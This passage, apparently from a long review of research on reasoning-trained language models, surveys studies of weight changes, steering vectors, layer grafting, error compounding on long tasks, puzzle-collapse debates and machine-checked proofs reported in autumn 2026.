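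The two models with the smallest share of changed weights, 4–5%, are not reasoning models. Both went through preference tuning, which trains a model on judgements of existing answers and uses no verifier. Training changed 14% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 31.5% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model trained with GRPO.

The changes reached nearly every layer and were close to full rank, so no small set of directions could summarise them. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The restricted models ended up with nearly the same weights as the originals and did at least as well on average. On MATH500, one scored 72.2%, against 69.8% for full training. The frozen weights evidently did not need to change, though the researchers could identify them only after a full run.

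The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation in these counts probably comes largely from how familiar the training text is to the model. RLVR trains the model on its own answers, which already have a fairly high probability, so it needs only small adjustments. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained to imitate its own correct answers, 91% of its weights stayed the same, but preference tuning on unfamiliar text changed more than 92% of the weights in two other models.

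### The three-gate account and the problem of rounding

Most of these models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so an adjustment of 0.00001 disappears when the software rounds the weight. Near 0.001, the spacing is smaller than Mukherjee and colleagues' cut-off, so their count can miss real changes.

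*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count, treating a weight as changed if its stored value differed at all. In its sample, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for imitation. The large difference between the two kinds of training remains, but the individual figures depend heavily on the rule. In DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, 46% of weights changed by this count, but only 23% in a later study that used the older cut-off. About 62% changed in ProRL, which was trained for much longer.

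Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates". The first limits the size of each update. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own answers, and clipping or an explicit penalty keeps each step small. If one step moves the model's output probabilities by a divergence of at most K, then for small steps the change Δ in the weights satisfies approximately

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update and μ is a lower bound on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights being changed. This bound covers a single step, so it does not by itself limit the total change over thousands of steps.

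The second gate concerns where the update goes. A weight matrix can be split into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them, and the strongest are called principal directions. For an update ΔW, the angle θ through which the top k directions turn satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ

where γ is the gap in strength between direction k and the next one. Small updates therefore leave well-separated principal directions almost in place. Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure left by pretraining steers updates towards other directions, where they disturb the model less.

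The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest updates, so many of the weights that appear unchanged had updates too small to record. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to make the updates larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite other researchers who found that it mostly disappears when the weights are stored at 32-bit precision.

This is a strong objection to taking the counts literally, but Zhu and colleagues reply that rounding cannot explain everything, because their training software does gradient and optimiser calculations at higher precision and the visible changes occur in consistent places. Across five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, the overlap between changed weights in one middle layer was about 0.58, where 1 is complete agreement and chance would give about 0.43. The changes tended to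 occur in weights close to zero and outside the weights that matter most to the principal directions. Rounding alone would produce some of the concentration in small weights, since the format records finer changes to them.

They also rearranged the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without changing what the layers computed. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This shows that the pattern depends on how pretraining arranged the weights. However, the drop is partly a result of the experiment's design, because comparing positions means little once the weights have moved.

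A training test by Zhu and colleagues gives better support. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model but let only some of its weights change. Updating about 70% of the weights, chosen to leave out large principal weights, closely followed full training and reached similar accuracy. Updating only the principal half gave the worst training curve of the options they tried.

### What happens when two trained models are averaged

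In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of models trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. The models mostly did not combine easily, though one might expect them to if reinforcement learning makes small changes in out-of-the-way places.

Two 7-billion-parameter RLVR models averaged 89.1% on GSM8K and 76.3% on the MATH benchmark. Merging them produced a model that scored 82.4% and 63.0%, lower than the model both were trained from. By contrast, merging two supervised models of the same size produced a model that scored 94.2% on GSM8K, well above either original model, and 71.9% on MATH, about level with the better of the two. The contrast is weaker at 1.5 billion parameters, where merging the supervised models raised the GSM8K score by 2 points but lowered the MATH score by 4.

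Within each layer, the updates of two RLVR models were almost at right angles, so the direction of one is almost no help in predicting the direction of the other. This is compatible with the overlap Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated ways. Wu and colleagues suggest that each run learns its own fragile shortcut. However, the supervised and reinforcement-trained pairs came from different public projects, so they differ in more than training method. The merging results still show that changes that look minor in the weights can greatly affect performance.

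### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Counting changed weights can't show what the changes do. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of reasoning training by steering the base model. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. Another four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, was trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

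The experiment has four steps:

1. The reasoning models answer about 12,000 questions from a broad knowledge test. The researchers average the activations within each sentence and train a sparse autoencoder with a deliberately tiny dictionary. The final versions have between 5 and 15 categories, and each sentence can activate at most three.
2. A language model names the categories from example sentences. They include "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results".
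3. For each category, the researchers train a steering vector for the base model. They find places where the two models would write different next tokens, and adjust the vector so that the base model's choice moves towards the reasoning model's. A small extra network sets the strength.
4. The two models then run side by side on test problems. When they agree on the next token, the system writes it. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, the matching vector steers the base model, and the base model writes the token.

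Venhoff and colleagues call the result a hybrid model. The base model supplies the words, and the reasoning model decides when to steer and towards which category. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero pair on MATH500, the base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap. The last column below covers 1,000 further problems from the MATH collection. A negative figure means steering made the base model worse.

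| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | distillation | −3% | 6% | −9% |
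| R1-Distill 8B | distillation | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| R1-Distill 14B | distillation | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| R1-Distill 32B | distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Recovery averages about 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and about 8.5% for the four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the distilled group, which matches the table only if QwQ-32B is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model can already perform, while distillation also teaches new kinds of steps.

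The 32-billion-parameter models are the fairest to compare because all three share a base model and finish with similar scores. Recovery on MATH500 is 60% after reinforcement learning and about 15% for the other two. The smaller pairs are harder to compare. At 1.5 billion parameters, the two models started from different base models, and the distilled one scores 93% on MATH500 while the reinforcement-trained one scores 59%.

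Control tests show that the choice of category matters. On two of the reinforcement-trained pairs, the full system recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500, compared with 20–28% when it used randomly picked categories. Replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the base model worse than it was without steering.

The hybrid still depends on a trained reasoning model, which runs beside the base model the whole time and flags each token where the two would diverge. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering is too sparse to pass along answers, since it affects only about 5–12% of tokens in the reinforcement-trained pairs. But choosing among 15 vectors at 50 places in a 500-token solution could carry up to 195 bits, and specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. Nothing suggests that the vectors encode answers this way, but sparseness alone does not rule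 out that some of the problem-solving comes from the reasoning model.

Low recovery is also ambiguous. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it could mean that distillation created new mechanisms or just that their method failed to find suitable vectors. In the two larger reinforcement-trained pairs, steering did not recover 40–51% of the gap on the MATH problems.

### A direction that triggers backtracking in only one model

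The 8-billion-parameter distilled model, which steering failed to reproduce, is also the subject of a more detailed study. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, examined backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. (Whether backtracking actually corrects errors on long tasks is a separate question.)

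GPT-4o marked the places in 300 reasoning traces where the distilled model backtracked. The researchers fed the same traces to the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded its activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each of those places. They subtracted the average activation across the traces, which left a direction associated with upcoming backtracking. They computed a second direction from the distilled model's activations, and the two were quite similar (cosine similarity 0.74, where 1 means the same direction).

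Adding either direction to the distilled model made it write words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding either to the base model did not. The base model's direction also did not directly raise the probability of the word "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract.

The base model thus already contained a signal that can trigger backtracking, but did not backtrack in response to it. Training either created the backtracking behavior or connected the signal to it. An "existing direction" is therefore weaker evidence of an existing ability than the phrase implies. Ward and colleagues tested only this pair of models and call the result an existence proof. The direction was often active where no backtracking followed, so it is at most part of the mechanism.

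### How the written trace changes the model's state

Reasoning training might also help a model work out the answer sooner. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B: two pretrained models, two instruction-tuned models and three reasoning models. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the correct answer from a model's activations before the model had written anything, and compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's written answers.

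On true-or-false questions based on MATH problems, the best of the later models beat the base model by 49 points in written answers but by only 11 points when measured with the probe. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, the gains were 30 points in written answers and 2 points with the probe. Some of the gain in written answers may come from following the question format better, but little of it seems to come from understanding the problem better at the outset.

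As the models wrote their traces on reasoning tasks, the correct answer became easier to read from their activations, and training increased this effect. In further tests, the improvement came mainly from the content of the trace. Extra computation alone was not enough, much as rows of dots did not help the models in the 2022 chain-of-thought experiments. Differences between the models' weights had little direct influence. On this evidence, training works largely by changing what the model writes, which then changes its internal state.

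In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined what that text contains. They collected traces for 8,262 problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from instruction-tuned models built on the same bases. They used another language model to label conversation-like passages, such as questions followed by answers or a clash between two viewpoints. After controlling for length, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those of DeepSeek-V3, its instruction-tuned counterpart, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were even larger.

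To test whether this style affects accuracy, Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on the 8-billion-parameter distilled model that Ward and colleagues studied. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversational text. Amplifying it raised accuracy on Countdown puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing the activations in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8%.

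Kim and colleagues interpret this as a simulated debate among perspectives with different personalities and expertise. The experiment also supports a simpler explanation. Much of the gain may come from the model checking its work, which does not require distinct simulated speakers. Amplifying the feature made the model verify results, backtrack and set subgoals more often, and an "Oh!" in the middle of a calculation is a natural cue to check it. Randomly chosen conversational features helped too, but only by about 4 points more than random features of other kinds. Under either explanation, adding one direction doubled the model's accuracy on this task without changing its weights.

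### Moving layers from one model to another

A steering vector adds a single direction, whereas a graft copies whole layers. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set had a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning model of the same shape.

They first measured the similarity between activations at different points in a model, and used a technique from brain imaging to place every layer on a single scale. They compared the base and reasoning models and found that the layers that had shifted most formed a continuous block, 15–35% of the total. They then copied that block from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one, with no further training.

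Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points on 87 MATH problems, 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points on AIME 2025. Blocks of the same size that did not overlap the chosen one lowered accuracy on average. With the chosen blocks, the models still solved 92% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82% with the other blocks. The gains are modest and uneven, and two of the six models got slightly worse on AIME 2024.

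The grafted models also tended to write longer solutions. Forcing the original models to keep writing did not consistently produce the same gains, though it worked better than the graft for two models on the MATH problems. The study also can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of other training, because three of the donor models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the other three had imitation training, reinforcement learning and preference tuning.

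Lee and colleagues found that the layers whose activations had shifted most were not the layers whose weights had changed most. Across twelve comparisons, the median correlation between weight change and activation shift was −0.01. The size of the weight changes is therefore a poor guide to where, or how much, a model's processing has changed.

### Does a small change rule out a new ability?

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested an even smaller edit in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RLVR to train one steering vector at the last layer. This closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and the fully trained model across six mathematics tests.

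The vector worked mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step", and the vector closed much less of the gap.

If one opening word brings that much improvement, the base model could already solve those problems and mostly needed a better start. The small size of the edit does not show this, because changing one character can fix a computer program that could not do its job before. Researchers have to test what the original model can do without the edit, as Sinii and colleagues did by adding the word to the prompt.

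Venhoff and colleagues' 76% can't settle the matter either. Their base and hybrid models made one attempt at each problem, always choosing the most probable token, and a model can score higher on single attempts without gaining coverage. A better test would be whether the hybrid solves problems that the reasoning model solves but the base model fails in hundreds of attempts. None of the steering or grafting studies reports this test.

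The recovered gap was also measured only on school and competition mathematics, not on programming or long agent tasks, and the categories behind it lean towards numerical work. Apart from the weight count for R1-Zero and the text analysis of R1, these experiments used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the steering and grafting experiments used none above 32 billion. Outsiders cannot make any of these internal measurements on the strongest closed models of late 2026.

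## Matched tests on long tasks: are many-step answers more reliable?

Most studies of reasoning training use competition problems, which take a page or two of working. To test longer work, several research groups have built tasks they can extend to hundreds of steps. Some groups compared reasoning and standard models from the same family, and others compared one model with thinking on and off.

### How errors compound

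Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake. It then completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting p^H equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length that the model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
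|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that single-step tests understate progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a test score but lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

Real models break both assumptions. The formula overestimates success when a model's accuracy falls during a task, and it underestimates success when the model can repair its mistakes. A model that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it would have about a 50% chance of completing 693 steps rather than 69. Reasoning training could reduce errors at each step, keep accuracy from falling, or help the model repair mistakes, and a final score doesn't show which.

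### A long task that needs no planning

Most long tasks require a model to make a plan and carry it out. Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, they named words from the list, and the model had to report the running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after those two words is 57. After "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), it falls to −39.

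In the first experiment, each turn named one word, and the models had to answer without a reasoning trace. The experiment tested Google's Gemma3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion, with thinking off). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model started well above that level, so its accuracy must have fallen.

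The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Errors arose when they had to do both while keeping a running total. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because the model sees its own earlier errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong.

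Length alone did some harm, since accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history. But accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and after a run of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation. Even standard models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

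With thinking on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This is good evidence that a reasoning model can be more reliable on a long task, but it doesn't show that the training is responsible. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning optimizes models for completing the task rather than producing a likely continuation. They also point out that the software deletes old reasoning traces from the conversation, and that the new traces didn't refer back to earlier answers. A model that doesn't use its earlier answers can't pick up errors from them. When the researchers let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns, it also stayed accurate for much longer, with no extra training.

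Gemma3 models, which are standard models, still got worse as the planted errors increased, even when told to think step by step. However, they stopped writing steps unless their earlier traces stayed in the conversation, so the researchers left the traces in and planted errors there too. The Gemma3 and Qwen3 tests therefore differ in what the models could see as well as in their training.

When told to recheck the total on every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for more text. Qwen3 models with thinking on gained almost nothing from the instruction and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

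Self-conditioning may also occur in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. This estimate is rough because it is often debatable which step in such tasks was wrong.

### Writing steps and training to write them

The researchers next put many words into a single turn and looked for the largest number for which a model gave the right total at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which had to answer without a reasoning trace, handled fewer than four, while DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model, handled more than 100. Among the commercial models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, R1's result corresponds to at most one error in about 450 steps and GPT-5's to one in about 9,750. Developers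 have since replaced all these models, and current systems can probably handle far more steps.

The gap between V3 and R1 is poor evidence about training, because only R1 could write out its reasoning before answering. In a smaller test with two words per turn, every Gemma3 and Qwen3 model failed when it had to answer directly. All of them could do the task once they were allowed to write out their reasoning, including the Gemma3 models, which have no thinking mode and were only told to think step by step. The same instruction also let standard models complete more steps in one turn, though models trained with reinforcement learning completed still more. Writing thus accounts for a large part of the difference, and training probably adds to it.

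It also matters that each step can build on the one before. Sinha and colleagues used the same number of tokens to generate many short answers from Gemma3-12B and took a majority vote, but this helped only slightly.

### Apple's puzzles and the collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested planning and execution together. The researchers, at Apple, used four puzzles:

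- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers change sides by sliding forward or jumping over one another, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
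- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The main comparisons were between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a program checked every move.

On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though this happened at larger sizes for the reasoning models. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size where their accuracy reached zero they began to write less, mostly while still well below their token limits. Giving them the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning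 models are limited in exact computation and may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Individual moves seem to get harder as the puzzle grows, even though the rules stay the same. A constant error rate per move can't explain such a sharp collapse. With eight disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on typically made its first wrong move around move 40. At that error rate, it would fail roughly half the time on the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet it solved that puzzle almost every time. It also made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

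### Output limits, impossible puzzles and reruns

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the study counted faults in its design as failures of reasoning. The clearest fault was in the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Models received a score of zero for not solving these impossible cases.

Lawsen also argued that long answers run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came at well below that size, and suggested that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. One replication recorded a model breaking off "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. But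 there were few trials, and this program is a standard textbook exercise. Writing it shows that a model can reproduce the procedure, but not that it can carry out all 32,767 moves without error.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the collapse remained. Most models still failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and their first errors in Tower of Hanoi came far too early for an output limit to have caused them. Running R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of tokens, also did not prevent the collapse.

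Sinha and colleagues interpret the failures as execution errors, since the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. This explanation fits Tower of Hanoi well but is less natural for River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only about four valid moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split Tower of Hanoi into short stages so that no single answer was long, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without end. Output length was therefore not the main obstacle, at least for this model.

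On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The 100-pair puzzle takes nearly 200 moves, but they follow a simple repeating pattern in which one pair ferries the others across. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat were much harder, although their solutions are far shorter. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure for comparing the difficulty of different puzzles.

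Newer models can solve more complex puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles of this kind, each at several levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro was reliable up to the fifth or sixth level on most of them, with Gemini 3 Pro close behind, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on puzzles with many constraints or planning steps. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro solved block-stacking problems that conventional planning programs could not. Its thinking tokens grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas Shojaee and colleagues saw a decline. These results make a fixed barrier less likely, but the papers either compare different products or study a single one, so they can't show how much reasoning training contributed.

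### Long calculations with and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested more recent systems, along with matched pairs of small ones. Each problem has a hidden rule made of many terms. A term holds if three particular bits out of 12 are all 1 and another bit switches the term on. The rule outputs 1 if an odd number of terms hold. The model receives the first g terms and 32 examples, and has to identify the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel that out. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

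On problems with few known terms, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B did much better than the instruct version, but by 31 terms it too was close to guessing. (The comparison may understate the effect of reasoning training, since recent Qwen instruct models also reason at length.) OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both set to high reasoning effort, lasted longer but failed in the same way:

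| Model | 15 known terms | 127 known terms | 255 known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, running code | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

The decline more likely comes from mistakes in keeping track of many small steps than from a collapse in reasoning on unfamiliar problems, which is how Koplow and colleagues describe it. The models could evidently work out how to solve these problems, since they wrote programs that did so. But with 127 known terms and 32 examples, a single answer takes about 4,000 small checks. In a further test, smaller Qwen3 thinking models solved one problem with code and then had to find the next term with the program still in view but no way to run it, and their accuracy fell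 below 1%. Reasoning models of 2026 can be unreliable at long calculations when they work without running code, yet very reliable at the same calculations when they can run it, as many people now have them do.

### Chains of 128 logical steps

In a November 2026 test, standard models appeared more reliable than reasoning models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on chains of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", with random strings in place of the letters. The models had to judge whether the last item followed from the first. All seven instruction-tuned models were right every time on chains of 128 rules. Most of the nine reasoning models scored between 95% and 100%, but two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 85% and 70%.

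But the right answer was "True" for every chain, so a model that always said "True" would have scored 100%. Islam and colleagues also gave the models shorter chains in which an extra premise contradicted one of the middle links, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The instruction-tuned models mostly kept answering "True" and scored at or very near 0%. The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

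Two models built on the same base, Llama-3.1-8B, illustrate the problem. The instruction-tuned one scored 100% on the longest chains and 0% on the contradictions, while the one distilled from R1 scored 70% and 72.5%. The distilled model may be better at spotting contradictions, or it may just be more likely to give an answer other than "True". The prompt didn't specify how to answer when premises conflict, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Including as many false chains as true ones would have made this a much better test of reliability over many steps.

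### Recovering from errors

If the reasoning models' habit of writing "wait" and changing course repairs mistakes, it should help on long tasks. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked for such repairs in 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also take images. GPT-4o labelled the faults and habits in each response. The recovery rate is the share of responses with at least one fault that still reach the right answer:

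| Benchmark | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles (visual puzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge questions with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reading questions) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Thinking models recovered from errors 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as instruct models on three benchmarks, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on LogiQA2. On MathVista and MMMU, thinking models still scored higher overall because they made fewer logical errors in the first place. On LogiQA2, the instruct models did better because they took shortcuts that happened to work.

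The name "recovery" overstates how much correction this measure captures. One of the faults is a lucky guess, which Nyandwi and colleagues define as a right answer from wrong reasoning, so some of the recoveries involve no correction. A harmless slip in a long trace also counts the same as a serious one. Still, among the responses with faults, those in which the model corrected itself were right more often, by 39 percentage points.

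The other habits that thinking models show more often are less useful. Nyandwi and colleagues compared the accuracy of responses with and without each habit. In text-only models, responses with self-correction were 12 points more accurate than those without it, and responses that tried out hypotheses were 1 point more accurate, but responses that expressed uncertainty were 14 points less accurate. Models may express uncertainty more often on hard questions, so the researchers also compared repeated attempts at the same 250 mathematics problems by two versions of Qwen3-4B. Attempts with self-correction were right 27 points more often in the thinking version and 8 points more often in the instruct version. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference to accuracy in the thinking version.

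Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the strongest links to success, at about 80 points, but thinking models showed it no more often than instruct models. The 80-point figure is probably inflated because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the responses, and a judge with that information will tend to label the confidence in a wrong answer as misplaced.

Models can learn these habits without reinforcement learning. The study compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B trained from the same base model using only imitation, one on long reasoning traces and the other on ordinary instructions. The version trained on reasoning traces corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1% for the other. All the problems in the study are fairly short, so it remains unclear whether models can correct errors as fast as they make them over hundreds of steps.

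### The machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026

Some systems built on reasoning models have produced correct arguments far longer than anything in these tests. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours and that a computer checked the proof. Koplow and colleagues cite this result as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to solve problems unlike those in their training data.

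Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude, and says he guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes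 his own computer checks, which confirmed both this proof and a later 76,000-line version.

These proofs show that systems of this kind can produce very long chains of correct inference, but not that the underlying models rarely make mistakes. To have a 50% chance of writing even the shorter version in one pass without error, a model would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 110,000 lines. Lean makes such accuracy unnecessary because it rejects faulty steps and the system can try again. With a perfect checker, errors use time and computing power but don't accumulate, so the compounding formula no longer applies. These successes also don't show how often the systems fail, because failed attempts aren't published.

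Reasoning training may well have been essential to these results, but we can't tell from the proofs how much it contributed. The systems also had tools, larger and newer base models, enormous amounts of computing power and, for the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician guiding the approach. Only the companies could run a matched test, in which a standard model built from the same base model would get the same checker, computing power and human help.

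## Tests on facts, judgement and unanswerable questions

The systems that produced the proofs of autumn 2026 could test every step against a perfect checker, but most everyday uses of a language model have no such checker. Ordinary RLVR also doesn't directly reward weighing up unreliable sources or admitting that a question has no answer, so tests of these tasks show how far the gains from checkable problems carry over. The most useful tests compare the same model with thinking on and off. This isolates the effect of the written trace, but doesn't show everything the training changed.

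### Recalling facts

On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, thinking corrected more of Qwen3-8B's answers than it spoiled. Wang and colleagues found the same at four other sizes:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Right answers that thinking spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7% | 31.6% | 5.4% |
| 4B | 39.8% | 46.1% | 5.8% |
| 8B | 52.2% | 56.4% | 7.5% |
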